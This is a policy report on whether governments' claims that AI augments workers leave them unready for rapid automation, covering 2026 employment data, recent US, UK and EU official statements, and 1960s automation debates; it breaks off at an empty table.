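# Official claims that AI complements workers, and government readiness for rapid automation

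## Augmentation, replacement and what readiness means

Many governments make complementarity claims, which are official statements that artificial intelligence (AI) will help people do their jobs rather than replace them. Economists call this effect augmentation, or complementarity. AI raises the value or output of a worker's labour, and the worker stays employed. Under substitution, AI does work that a firm used to pay a person to do. Displacement occurs when people lose jobs, or are never hired, because of substitution.

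The claim that AI will complement workers may be true, and augmentation may be a sensible goal for a government. But if the claim is wrong, officials who expected augmentation may not have the data, plans or money they need to respond to a sudden wave of job losses.

### How one tool can help workers or replace them

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A customer support agent reads a complaint, looks up the account, finds the relevant policy, writes an answer, calms an angry caller and decides when to bend the rules on a refund. AI might do the first four well and the last two badly, but the effect on the agent would depend on more than the AI's abilities.

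*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a large call centre where an AI assistant raised agents' productivity by 15 percent. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 percent more issues an hour. The most skilled agents got no faster, and the quality of their answers fell slightly.

Suppose a centre like that has 100 agents who resolve 10,000 issues a week. With the assistant, they could resolve 11,500, or 87 of them could resolve the original 10,000. Which happens depends largely on demand. If wages are the centre's only cost and it passes the whole saving on to buyers, it needs 100 × 1.15^(ε − 1) agents, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by one percent. At an elasticity of 0.3 the centre needs 91 agents, at 1 it still needs 100, and at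 1.5 it needs 107. The elasticity for customer support is probably near the low end, since people mostly call because something broke. But firms also ration help with long hold times, and cheaper help might bring back callers who had given up.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a starker example from retail. When four checkout kiosks and one overseer replace four cashiers, output per worker rises, but employment falls because shoppers do not buy much more at an automatic till.

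The firm can take the agent off a task altogether only if the AI is reliable and cheap enough. In a hypothetical case, an agent resolves an issue for $5, the AI does it for $0.50, and each extra mistake by the AI costs $50 in refunds and lost business. If the AI makes extra mistakes in 2 percent of cases, its cost rises to $1.50 per issue and the firm lets it answer alone. At 10 percent, the cost is $5.50 and the firm keeps the agent. If a person has to check every answer, and each check costs $4 in working time, nearly all of the saving disappears. Tawil makes this point about high-stakes work, where a model that is right 99 percent of the time may still need someone to check everything it produces.

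Within one job, AI may replace a support agent on password resets but only assist on disputed bills. A task can move from assistance to replacement when AI's error rates or prices fall, so the claim that "AI augments support agents" could be accurate one year and wrong two years later, even if no policy changed.

The other way to avoid job cuts is to give agents new tasks. The centre could move them to reviewing doubtful answers, writing the help pages that the AI draws on, or ringing customers who seem about to leave. Tawil stresses that the firm decides whether to redeploy people or shed them as productivity rises.

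Skill and seniority are poor guides to whose job is safe from AI. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason Furman (2026) compares two White House offices that hire similar people. Furman chaired one of them, the Council of Economic Advisers, under President Obama. Junior staff there mainly analyse data and write, so Furman thinks that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of 35 did. Junior staff at the National Economic Council spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions, and Furman thinks most of them are safer than even some senior economists at the other office.

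Researchers call a task or occupation "exposed" when AI could change how people do it. The economist Jed Kolko told EconoFact (2026) that exposure can mean either that AI automates a task or that it helps the person doing it. For *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model classify 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 economies by what automation of any kind, including AI, could feasibly do there. For roughly half of the exposed tasks, both substitution and augmentation were feasible and neither clearly predominated. Among the rest, pure substitution outnumbered pure augmentation in every country. These results are a model's judgements about feasibility, not counts of jobs, but they suggest that technology alone does not determine whether automation replaces or augments workers.

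### Rapid automation and the five parts of readiness

Rapid automation means displacing workers across many occupations within months or a few years, faster than they can find comparable work. Its speed distinguishes it from ordinary technological change. SIEPR's brief observes that a transformation over three years poses a different policy problem from the same transformation over 20 years, since a slower one lets workers retire, retrain or move. The problem also depends on how many people lose work. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts forecasts of a half-point rise in unemployment, which would be manageable, with forecasts of a 20 percent unemployment rate.

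Readiness means having five things in working order before a shock arrives. In one such shock, most of a country's call centres, insurers and accounting firms would stop hiring and begin cutting staff in the same year.

1. Data: the labour ministry would need to see this within weeks or months, by occupation and age. Much existing data is too coarse. The main US government survey of business AI use, as Tawil notes, asks firms whether they use AI and not how much.
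2. Plans: someone would need to have worked out what to do, and tested it against scenarios, meaning possible futures that planners describe without claiming that they will happen.
3. Legal powers: ministers would need authority to extend benefits or open new schemes without months of legislation.
4. Money: funds would need to grow with the number of claims.
5. Delivery: offices, staff and computer systems would have to be able to pay and place people in large numbers.

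A gap in one part can make the others less effective. Money does little good if the payment system crashes, and good data is of limited use to an agency with no authority to act on it. Governments can connect the parts with a trigger, a rule agreed in advance that starts a measure when an indicator crosses a set threshold.

### Forecast, goal and reassurance

A minister who says that AI will help workers may be predicting that it will, stating a policy goal, or trying to reassure people. These are easy to confuse because the wording is often the same.

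A forecast can be checked against employment figures if it specifies a measure and a date. *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026), from the US technology think tank ITIF, is by a writer who once bet that unemployment would be below 7.5 percent ten years later, and won. Most forecasters risk less than that. But most of the decade had passed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and unemployment can be low overall even when the job market for new graduates is bad. Tawil quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as saying that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", but this claim has no date by which it could be proved wrong.

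A goal, unlike a forecast, can't be proved wrong by what happens to jobs. The economist David Autor has written that AI could help restore middle-skill jobs if people use it well, and adds that this is "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". Gene Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, wants full employment to be the goal of policy even if AI leads to major job loss. Falling employment would, if anything, make that goal more urgent. We can test whether a government means such a goal by looking at its taxes, spending and laws.

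A reassuring statement succeeds if it keeps people calm, whether or not its prediction comes true. Opinion surveys could show whether it kept people calm, and internal documents could show whether officials believed it, but employment figures cannot show either.

The distinction matters for readiness because a budget office needs a forecast. If it mistakes a goal or a reassurance for a forecast, it plans for a future that nobody has predicted.

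### Employment in late 2026

The claim that AI complements workers has so far held up as a forecast of total employment. According to SIEPR's brief, US unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. In Census Bureau data, only 5 percent of firms report any effect of AI on their employment, and as many report gains as losses.

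The evidence is different for people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for many US employers. Their main panel covers the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare employment by age.

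Total employment in the panel rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The study's headline figure is the 19 percent gap between young workers' employment in the exposed occupations and the level it would have reached had it grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in the data to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

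Firms reduced young people's employment by hiring fewer of them. Rates of leaving and dismissal also fell, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least. The study also used data from the AI company Anthropic, which classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands a task over (automating use) or works on it with the model (complementary use). Young workers' employment fell where automating use was common. Complementary use was associated with small gains for workers over 40. AI seems to be augmenting some workers while replacing others.

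It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim a causal estimate. In their primary sample for this test, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth, but controlling for the share of college graduates reduces the difference to 9 points. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then declined. However, they had returned to their earlier relative position by November 2022 and kept falling, which the end of the boom would not explain.

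The most serious limit is probably the sample, because ADP's panel leans towards large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the panel showed a 13-point gap between the most and least exposed fifths, while the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, showed a gap of only 2 points. The results are close for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration. Some young people may have found work at firms outside the panel.

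Other studies have found different results. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, whose work is reviewed in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, found that unemployment rose less in more exposed occupations, but the survey they used is too small to show much about narrow age groups. A June 2026 note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a study by Johnston and Makridis that links exposure to higher employment across whole sectors.

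None of this is rapid automation, but it shows how a claim that AI complements workers can be true for nearly everyone who has a job and still be false for people looking for their first one.

Experts read the same evidence differently, and Tawil sorts them into three groups. The alarmed, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade. They think models will soon manage most office tasks, employers will adopt them quickly, and new jobs will not appear fast enough. The patient, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the change to take decades, because AI still fails at long, complicated work, makes errors that people must catch, and requires firms to reorganise. The excited expect AI to create more work than it removes. Some of them, like Andreessen, trust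 markets to bring this about, while Autor and Brynjolfsson think it depends on how institutions steer the technology.

Both those alarmed about automation and those content to wait could cite test results from March 2026. Expert judges rated OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at least as good as professionals on 83 percent of a set of well-specified office tasks, but the best system on a test of multi-day freelance projects completed about 4 percent to a human standard. Stronger models have come out since.

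A government that claims AI complements workers can draw on the arguments of the patient or the excited, but the two support different conclusions. Slow adoption is a reason to expect replacement to come later, but not a reason to expect augmentation in the end. Tawil warns that a research breakthrough could abruptly end a period in which the patient view looks right. Tawil also thinks all three groups could support better data and trials of training and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a lower-paid job.

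### From the claim to unreadiness

The thesis that complementarity claims make states less ready depends on a chain of causes. A government says that AI will augment workers. Its officials then build augmentation into the planning baseline, the single expected future on which they base budgets and programmes. Since the baseline contains no mass displacement, they write only mild scenarios or none. Without a severe scenario, nobody has much reason to pay for faster statistics or to design benefits and training for very large numbers of people. If displacement then comes quickly, the state lacks several of the five parts of readiness.

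Furman comes closest to stating the thesis directly. In the November 2026 essay, Furman worries that "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs" could keep people from honestly confronting what they face, but adds that the risks are not certain. The essay criticizes a group of fellow economists, many of whom had disliked Furman's remark that AI would now be preferable to 20 of the Council's staff. Applying the argument to governments takes an extra step, because a ministry can reassure the public in speeches and still plan for trouble.

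Others argue for early preparation without blaming the claim that AI complements workers. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from November 2026, says that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses does not excuse inaction. The US think tank SCSP (2026), in preliminary findings from a task force, says that waiting for a perfect picture is itself a choice. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm, while governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work.

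The first link in the chain can break, because an official can expect augmentation and still consider the alternative. In a speech published in May 2025, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr described a scenario in which AI mainly augments what people do, but he also asked listeners to consider much more sweeping changes to work (Federal Reserve, 2025).

Unreadiness may also result from tight budgets, weak administration, real uncertainty about timing, or political resistance to spending on a problem that has not arrived. Some gaps, such as the thin US safety net, existed long before officials said anything about AI. In *AI and Jobs*, the economist who writes as econjared attributes Americans' unusual fear of AI to the fact that they "operate without a net". Unreadiness could even lead to the official claims, since a government with nothing prepared has a good reason to tell people not to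 worry.

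## What national strategies and ministers say about AI and jobs

Since January 2025, officials in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have made different claims about AI and jobs. Some deny that AI will replace workers, some expect it to replace a few, and others describe only what they see today. Eight of their statements show the range.

Four of the sources are American. JD Vance made the boldest claim in his *Remarks* (2025) to the AI Action Summit in Paris, three weeks after becoming vice president. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July. Keith Sonderling, the deputy secretary of labor, described his department's part in that plan in a November 2025 blog post, *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce*. He returned to the subject in a conference speech, which MeriTalk reported in *DOL's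 Sonderling Touts AI Literacy as Key to Workforce Readiness*.

Three of the eight are British. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) at the request of the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. Ministers reported on its progress a year later in the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026). The third, the UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), is a written answer Andrew Western gave for the Department for Work and Pensions on 16 November 2026. The last of the eight is the Apply AI Strategy, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published in October 2025.

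| Statement | Claim about jobs | Use | View of displacement | Response if people lose work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vance, speech, February 2025 | AI "will never replace human beings" | Forecast and reassurance, next to a goal of job creation | A mistaken fear | None named |
| White House, action plan, July 2025 | AI will help Americans by "complementing their work—not replacing it" | Worded as a forecast, listed as a principle | Ruled out in the introduction, expected for some workers later on | Retraining from existing funds, guidance to states, pilots, scenario planning |
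| Sonderling, blog post, November 2025 | The main challenge is probably the speed of change, not job loss | Forecast | Possible, but secondary | A research hub and retraining pilots |
| Sonderling, speech covered by MeriTalk | AI will change jobs and augment labour rather than eliminate positions | Forecast and reassurance | Possible, and the Labor Department's responsibility | Training in AI literacy |
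| UK government, action plan, January 2025 | AI will replace some jobs, augment many and create an unknown number | Forecast | Certain for some jobs, with timing unclear | Opportunities to reskill |
| UK government, progress report, January 2026 | AI will reshape work, and policy will make sure it boosts jobs | Goal | Implied, not named | Training, and a unit to advise when new policies are needed |
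| UK Parliament, written answer, November 2026 | "Little evidence" of replacement today | Description of the present | Not yet visible, but worth monitoring | Training, and research to help the government respond to shocks |
| European Commission, strategy, October 2025 | AI is "already supporting jobs" | Description of the present, with a goal of responsible use | A remaining concern, with some sectors at risk | Training for workers at risk, and monitoring |

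Of the eight statements, only Vance's claims solely that AI will augment workers. Six of the others mention job loss or replacement as at least a possibility, and the British progress report hints at it. Only the American action plan and the European strategy contain measures specifically for workers whom AI displaces or may displace, and none of the eight contains a plan for rapid automation.

The claim that AI complements workers appears in three of the eight statements, all three of them American. The British and European texts are optimistic about AI but do not rule out job losses. The sample is small, with eight statements from three governments, and excludes China, India, Japan and other countries with AI strategies.

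### Predictions, principles and descriptions of the present

Vance promised that the administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path" so that it could create jobs. Less than a minute later, he moved from this goal to a forecast. He agreed with a point by India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and said that AI would make people more productive and would never replace them.

Taken literally, this prediction is about human beings, not their jobs, but Vance added that AI executives who talk about replacing workers "miss the point", so he seems to have meant jobs too. The prediction is of little use to a budget office on either a strict or a loose reading. If it means that AI will replace no workers, it is false as soon as one firm replaces one worker with AI. A looser claim about total employment could not be disproved by any number of bad years, because Vance gave no date by which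 new jobs had to appear.

Vance's speech makes more sense as reassurance. He told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that people at such conferences tended to be too risk-averse. He wanted European governments to regulate less and be more optimistic about AI.

It is harder to tell whether the White House's claim is a forecast or a goal. "AI will" sounds like a forecast, but the sentence appears under a list of principles, in a document that its signatories describe as a set of policy goals. If complementarity is a goal, the plan should contain something that makes employers more likely to augment workers than to replace them.

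In one clear example from the plan, the Treasury is to issue guidance that many AI training programmes qualify for existing tax relief, which lets employers reimburse workers' training costs tax-free. This makes retraining an employee a little cheaper, and the White House says it will help preserve jobs. But the plan also calls for a "try-first" culture of AI adoption across American industry, without distinguishing between firms that use AI to help their staff and firms that use it to replace them. This policy speeds up both kinds of adoption, so it is not aimed at complementarity in particular.

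The same is true elsewhere. British ministers want the fastest AI adoption in the G7, and the European Commission has an "AI first" policy for companies. Clifford's plan lists AI assistants that free up to 20 percent of an employee's time as a benefit. As in the call centre, an office of 100 people could use that time to do more work or do the same work with 80 people, and the plan gives no reason to expect one over the other.

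The push for adoption also gives officials a motive to reassure people. Sonderling told the conference that fear-based headlines about job losses discourage firms and workers from adopting AI, according to MeriTalk. He presented AI literacy training partly as a remedy for fear, on the theory that people who understood the basics would not worry about a robot taking their job. Training may reassure someone whose fear is exaggerated, but a junior analyst who learns what the latest models can do might reasonably become more worried.

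Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, also links adoption to public confidence. She writes in the foreword to the UK government's progress report that Britain will succeed only if people trust that AI is safe and the government supports them through the changes it brings. This is a better use of reassurance because it commits the government to providing support, and voters can hold ministers to that promise.

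In his written answer, Western said there was little evidence that employers were replacing workers with AI "today", and that the government was monitoring for future trends, including in entry-level jobs. Both statements could be true. He made no forecast and, on its face, the answer is not a reassurance. It is much more careful than anything in the American statements, and officials who took it literally would have no reason to assume that the present situation will last.

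Its weakness is the word "replacing", which is narrower than the question. The Labour MP Catherine Fookes had asked what the work and pensions secretary had discussed with Cabinet colleagues about AI's effect on the number of entry-level openings. Firms can cut such openings without replacing anyone, by not hiring, which is how young people's employment fell in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data. Someone looking for employers who swap workers for software could miss most of these lost openings. Western did not report any discussion with Cabinet colleagues, but he mentioned an AI taskforce that the government had launched in July 2026, which he said was meant to drive AI strategy and unlock growth.

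The European Commission's evidence has a similar gap. The Commission says that AI is already supporting jobs, and cites a survey in which 67 percent of European workers said that AI had helped them do their tasks faster. But people can work faster whether the number of jobs is rising or falling, and a survey of workers leaves out people who were not hired.

### Growth plans and job plans assume different futures

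All three governments expect far more from AI when they write about growth than when they write about work.

The White House predicts that an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance will happen at the same time. Clifford points out that developers trained the leading models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019, and expects similar growth by 2029. He thinks that if progress continues at that rate, AI will be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by then. The European Commission goes further and says that current advances are leading towards artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI able to perform any cognitive task that humans can.

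The Commission's section on the workforce, about a page before this remark, contains nothing comparable. There, the Commission describes AI as automating routine tasks and helping doctors, teachers and engineers to be more creative, and it offers training as the main response. If AI could perform any cognitive task, retraining as an analyst would not protect a displaced accountant. The Commission considers general intelligence close enough to justify a Frontier AI Initiative now, with free supercomputer time for the winners of model-building competitions, so it cannot easily dismiss this problem as distant.

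This combination is defensible, because AI could transform the economy and still complement workers, as the group that Tawil calls "the excited" expects. But that is a reason for optimism about the eventual outcome more than about the transition. The Industrial Revolution eventually made people much richer, but it also ruined the handloom weavers. A government that predicts another one has some reason to plan for workers who could lose their livelihoods along the way.

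Clifford comes close to making that argument. He writes that nobody can be certain what AI will look like in ten years, that experts on balance expect rapid progress to continue, and that the risks of underinvesting and underpreparing seem much greater than the risks of doing too much. He calls this an "asymmetric bet" and uses it to justify spending on computing power, talent and British AI companies. The same reasoning would apply at least as well to preparing for job losses. A tested plan for paying benefits to several hundred thousand extra claimants costs very little compared with a supercomputer, and it would also be of some use in an ordinary recession.

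Yet only one of the plan's 50 recommendations addresses job losses. In Recommendation 19, Clifford writes that AI will certainly replace some jobs and calls on the government to offer enough opportunities to reskill. He suggests learning from Singapore, which built a national online platform for AI skills, and from South Korea, which is adding AI and data literacy throughout its education system. These are sensible ideas for workers whose tasks are changing, but they offer little to a laid-off 55-year-old claims handler who needs an income next month.

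Clifford's plan for Britain openly expects AI to replace workers, yet it recommends much the same remedy, training, as the American officials who play replacement down. This is some evidence against the thesis that complementarity claims cause unreadiness. If those claims were the main obstacle, we would expect governments that don't make them to plan for something more severe. Clifford may have expected replacement to be limited or slow. If so, the assumption that matters is how quickly and how widely AI will replace workers, not whether it will replace any.

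Sonderling's blog post is unusual in putting speed first. He writes that the greatest challenge will "likely not be job loss, but rather the speed of the change itself", and that the system that trains and places workers must adapt in real time or fall behind. He is right to worry about speed, but he treats it as an alternative to job loss when it is one of the main causes of it.

### Provision for displaced workers

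The boldest denials come from Washington, but so does the most detailed provision for displaced workers.

The worker section of the American plan, which the policy archive behind AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full, begins by saying that AI will transform work in every industry and occupation and demands "a serious workforce response". It then recommends six actions:

1. Federal education and workforce programmes should make AI skills a core objective.
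2. The Treasury should clarify the tax relief for AI training.
3. Statistical agencies should study AI's effect on the labour market, including displacement, with data that they already collect.
4. The Labor Department should set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to publish regular analysis and plan for scenarios with different levels of AI impact.
5. The Labor Department should fund rapid retraining for people who lose jobs to AI, help states to identify them, and explain how states can use their Rapid Response funds, which normally pay for help after layoffs, to train workers before they lose their jobs.
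6. The Labor and Commerce Departments should pilot new approaches, for example to rapid retraining and to changes in the skills that entry-level jobs require.

Three of these six actions refer to displacement by name, although the plan's introduction says that AI will not replace Americans' work. The worker section evidently does not use that claim as a planning assumption. This is direct evidence that an administration can publicly deny that AI will replace Americans' work and still ask its officials to prepare for that outcome.

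The plan covers all five parts of readiness, but most of them only lightly. It relies on data that agencies already have. States and local workforce organisations would run the pilots using powers in two existing laws. The money for retraining comes from "available discretionary funding, where appropriate", so it would not grow automatically with the number of people who need it. The plan's worker section does not mention unemployment benefits or any other income for people while they retrain.

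Scenario planning is the action most relevant to the thesis, because it would make officials consider futures that the introduction rules out. It has been slow to start. Sonderling promised the hub for January 2026, but in June the department was still preparing to launch it "in the coming months", according to CDO Magazine (2026). The US Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page, which lists 41 founding partners including Amazon, OpenAI and Walmart, also describes the hub's work in the future tense. New government data projects are often late, and this one requires dozens of companies to share data, so the delay is not good evidence that the complementarity claim slowed the work.

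Official descriptions can also make these measures sound stronger or weaker than they are. In its July 2025 press release on the plan, the US Department of Labor listed funding for rapid retraining but left out the qualification about available money, which makes the commitment sound firmer than it is. The European Commission's strategy offers extra training, through a scheme called the Skills Guarantee, to workers in sectors that are restructuring or "at risk of displacement, including due to AI". *Preparing Europe's Workforce for the Age of AI*, the Commission's web page summarising the strategy, mentions only workers in sectors undergoing restructuring and omits the provision for displacement by AI.

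Sonderling accepts responsibility more plainly than most officials. If there is displacement, he told the conference, "that's back on the Department of Labor". But the response he described was more AI literacy training, which helps people use AI at work. If an employer replaced four bookkeepers with one who can use AI, this training would help the one who stayed more than the three who lost their jobs.

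British provision is broader but less specific. The government aims to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030, by its own count nearly a third of the workforce. Western's answer also lists apprenticeships and AI placements for young people under a jobs guarantee. These programmes are open to people whether or not AI threatens their jobs, so nobody has to prove that AI caused a layoff, which is often impossible. But programmes this broad may do little for the people who lose most.

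Ministers also point to jobs from building AI infrastructure. The British progress report credits five AI Growth Zones, areas with faster planning approval and better access to power for data centres, with more than 15,000 jobs. Britain has more than 30 million workers, so displacing just 1 percent of them would put more than 300,000 people out of work, about 20 times the number of jobs in the zones. Data centres might be worth building for other reasons, but they would not replace office jobs lost on that scale.

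Governments differ more on how to treat people who keep their jobs. Lawyers told Bloomberg Government that the American plan does not address discrimination, pay or other legal problems that can arise when employers use AI (*Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus*, 2025). By contrast, the European Commission (2025) announced plans in December 2025 for a quality jobs act to update worker protections, with consultation on how employers manage algorithms and AI. Such rules could make augmentation better for workers, and consultation might slow some layoffs. But rules on how software may supervise workers do not support people whose jobs have been automated.

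### Who decides when to do more

British statements about AI and job losses have become milder, while the government has set up new bodies to study the subject. In January 2025, Clifford said that AI would certainly replace some jobs, and proposed reskilling. In January 2026, ministers wrote more vaguely that AI would reshape work, but also created a unit on AI and the future of work, with a panel of experts from business and trade unions. By November, Western said only that there was little evidence of replacement, but the government had announced £23 million for an AI Economics Institute so that it could respond to "labour market shocks".

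Britain's official language became milder as its preparations improved, the opposite of what we would expect if soft language led to weak preparation. The comparison is not quite fair, because Clifford was an outside adviser and could be blunter than a minister. Ministers may also have chosen milder words because they now had preparations to cite. In either case, the change in rhetoric was a misleading guide to the trend in Britain's preparations.

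The unit's brief includes giving "timely advice on when new policies should be implemented", a task that none of the other seven statements assigns to anyone, and ministers say they want to protect communities from the mistakes of past industrial change. That is an admission that training may not be enough and that timing matters.

It still falls short of a trigger, because the progress report does not specify which indicator the unit will watch, how bad the numbers would have to be, or which policies it might recommend. Ministers could receive the advice and wait. The European Commission likewise promises to monitor the labour market to "spot potential disruptions" and to use the results to develop policy, so the policy would come after the disruption. That order is reasonable when change is slow, but if it were fast, officials would be designing a scheme, finding the money and perhaps passing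 a law while people were already losing their jobs.

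## What governments said in earlier automation debates, and what they prepared

Earlier governments also had to decide how much to prepare for job losses that had not yet happened. Four useful cases are the automation scare in the United States in the 1960s, the British debate over microchips in the late 1970s, a change of tone in Washington in 2017, and American trade with China after 2000. People who warned that machines would cause mass unemployment were mostly wrong about total employment, and their warnings seldom led to lasting programmes. Officials who expected displaced workers to adjust were more accurate about total employment, but they gave very little help to the people and towns that lost most.

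### The American automation scare

The US debate over automation began with reassurance, and alarm came later. Unemployment rose from 3.9 percent in 1947 to 5.7 percent in 1960. Kremen's *MDTA*, a history written for the Labor Department, describes congressional hearings in 1955 and 1960 on whether automation was to blame. Witnesses from industry and government denied that it would do lasting harm. James Mitchell, President Eisenhower's labor secretary, said that technology had historically moved workers up into more skilled jobs. But Walter Buckingham, a professor of industrial management, warned that "the worker displaced is not fired. He is the one who is not hired." His warning fits today's payroll data on young people.

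Eisenhower vetoed aid for depressed areas in 1958 and again in 1960. His stated objections were about cost and local responsibility, not about whether automation destroyed jobs, so the vetoes don't clearly show that reassurance led to unreadiness. Meanwhile, Mitchell's Labor Department studied retraining and wrote a contingency plan in case Congress passed no law for depressed areas. When Arthur Goldberg became labor secretary in 1961, he asked for the department's unused reports on training the unemployed.

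John F. Kennedy was alarmed about the size of the problem automation posed but fairly hopeful about the outcome. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the AFL-CIO Convention*, Kennedy (1960) told trade unionists that automation was "already threatening to destroy thousands of jobs and wipe out entire plants". In February 1962, a reporter asked him about a Labor Department estimate that machines replaced 1.8 million jobholders a year. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1962) called full employment in an age of automation the major domestic challenge of the sixties and said the country needed 25,000 new jobs a week for displaced workers and new entrants together. The two figures are inconsistent, since 25,000 a week is only 1.3 million a year. Kennedy also thought that a growing economy could absorb many of the people displaced.

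Kennedy's main response was the Manpower Development and Training Act, which he signed in March 1962. The U.S. Congress named unemployment from automation in the act's statement of purpose. Kennedy's original bill would have used federal money to pay for all the training and given trainees allowances for up to 52 weeks. His administration also wanted to pay people's moving costs. According to Kremen, a Senate committee dropped the moving costs, limited allowances to heads of families with work experience, and made states pay half the cost after two years. The House passed much the same version.

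The act could not have coped with displacement on the scale Kennedy was discussing. His message to Congress, quoted in *Automation and Job Loss* (Conversable Economist, 2014), proposed to train several hundred thousand people over four years. At 1.8 million a year, machines would have displaced about seven million in that time. The average trainee spent only 22 weeks in training, according to *MDTA and CETA* (Ginzberg, 1996). Eli Ginzberg, who chaired the act's advisory committee, thought this much too short to make people competitive even for entry-level jobs. He had asked Goldberg whether the law could also create jobs. Goldberg liked the idea, but the White House had told him that there would be a training act or no act.

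Economists disagreed about whether training was the right remedy. "Structuralists" thought new technology and declining industries had left many workers without the skills employers wanted. William McChesney Martin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, took this side in 1961. TIME's *Two Kinds of Unemployment* reported his warning that stimulating the whole economy to cure this kind of unemployment would cause inflation. Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, under Walter Heller, blamed unemployment on weak demand and wanted a large tax cut.

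Killingsworth (1979) points out in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* that when the Council was asking for a $13 billion tax cut, the training act had about $130 million. That was $72 for each of the 1.8 million people whom machines were supposedly replacing every year. The Council won, and Congress passed the tax cut early in 1964. Unemployment fell from 5.4 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965, and to 3.3 percent by early 1969.

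Charles Killingsworth, a structuralist, denied that the tax cut deserved the credit for the fall in unemployment. He calculated that the Vietnam War had lowered the 1969 rate by 0.9 points, by moving young men into the army and college, and that changes in how the government counted unemployment had lowered it by another 0.7. Without these effects, by his estimate, the rate would have been about 4.9 percent. His estimates supported his own side of the debate, and most of the fall came before the war peaked. But he also found that employment of less-educated men declined between 1965 and 1969, during a boom. Some of that decline was probably due to older men retiring. Even so, the national unemployment rate was a poor guide to how less-educated men were doing.

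The most radical warning came in March 1964, just as the tax cut took effect. In a letter to President Johnson, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, argued that computers and self-regulating machines were creating a system of almost unlimited output that needed less and less human labour. The committee estimated that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962 through its own efforts, and thought it might soon create no significant number. It called promises of jobs a "cruel and dangerous hoax" and wanted a guaranteed income for everyone. A White House lawyer replied that the president had already declared war on poverty and asked Congress for a commission on technology. Unemployment fell below 4 percent within two years of the letter.

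### The 1966 commission and the fate of its proposals

Johnson had requested the commission in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964), two weeks before the committee wrote to him. Its 14 members included Walter Reuther, who led the car workers' union, Thomas Watson of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. A writer in The New York Review of Books thought their task was to dispel fears of technological unemployment. *Technology and the American Economy* (National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, 1966) rejected both the idea that paid work was becoming obsolete and the "complacency" of people who saw no serious problem.

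The commission argued that unemployment falls only if output grows faster than the combined growth of output per hour and the labour force, minus any decline in average working hours. It put growth in output per hour at 2.8 percent a year for the whole economy and expected the labour force to grow by 1.9 percent, while hours had been falling by 0.3 or 0.4 percent. Output therefore had to grow by about 4.3 percent a year to keep unemployment steady. That was fast by American standards, but the economy had been growing slightly faster since 1960.

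The commission thought that tax and spending policy could maintain this pace because it saw no sign of a sharp break in technical progress. Its studies suggested that a major discovery took about 14 years to reach the market and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy, so anything likely to matter within a decade should already be visible. Its optimism depended on there being no sharp break. If output per hour rose by 10 percent a year, the economy would, by the same arithmetic, have to grow by more than 11 percent a year, far beyond anything a tax cut has achieved.

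The members also wanted to protect people whom growth did not reach. They proposed that the government act as employer of last resort, starting with $2 billion for about 500,000 public jobs and adding more each year as conditions required. They listed 5.3 million useful jobs that people with few skills could do in hospitals, schools, parks and elsewhere. At the same price per job, filling them all would have cost about $21 billion a year. They asked Congress to study a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a set floor, and called for better unemployment benefits. Benefits in the United States replaced only about 35 percent of former earnings, while those in Western Europe usually replaced more than half.

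An income floor and a public jobs scheme that could grow would have been real preparation for rapid automation, because neither required anyone to prove why a worker had lost a job. Congress eventually adopted parts of this programme, mostly for other reasons.

| Proposal in 1966 | What followed |
|---|---|
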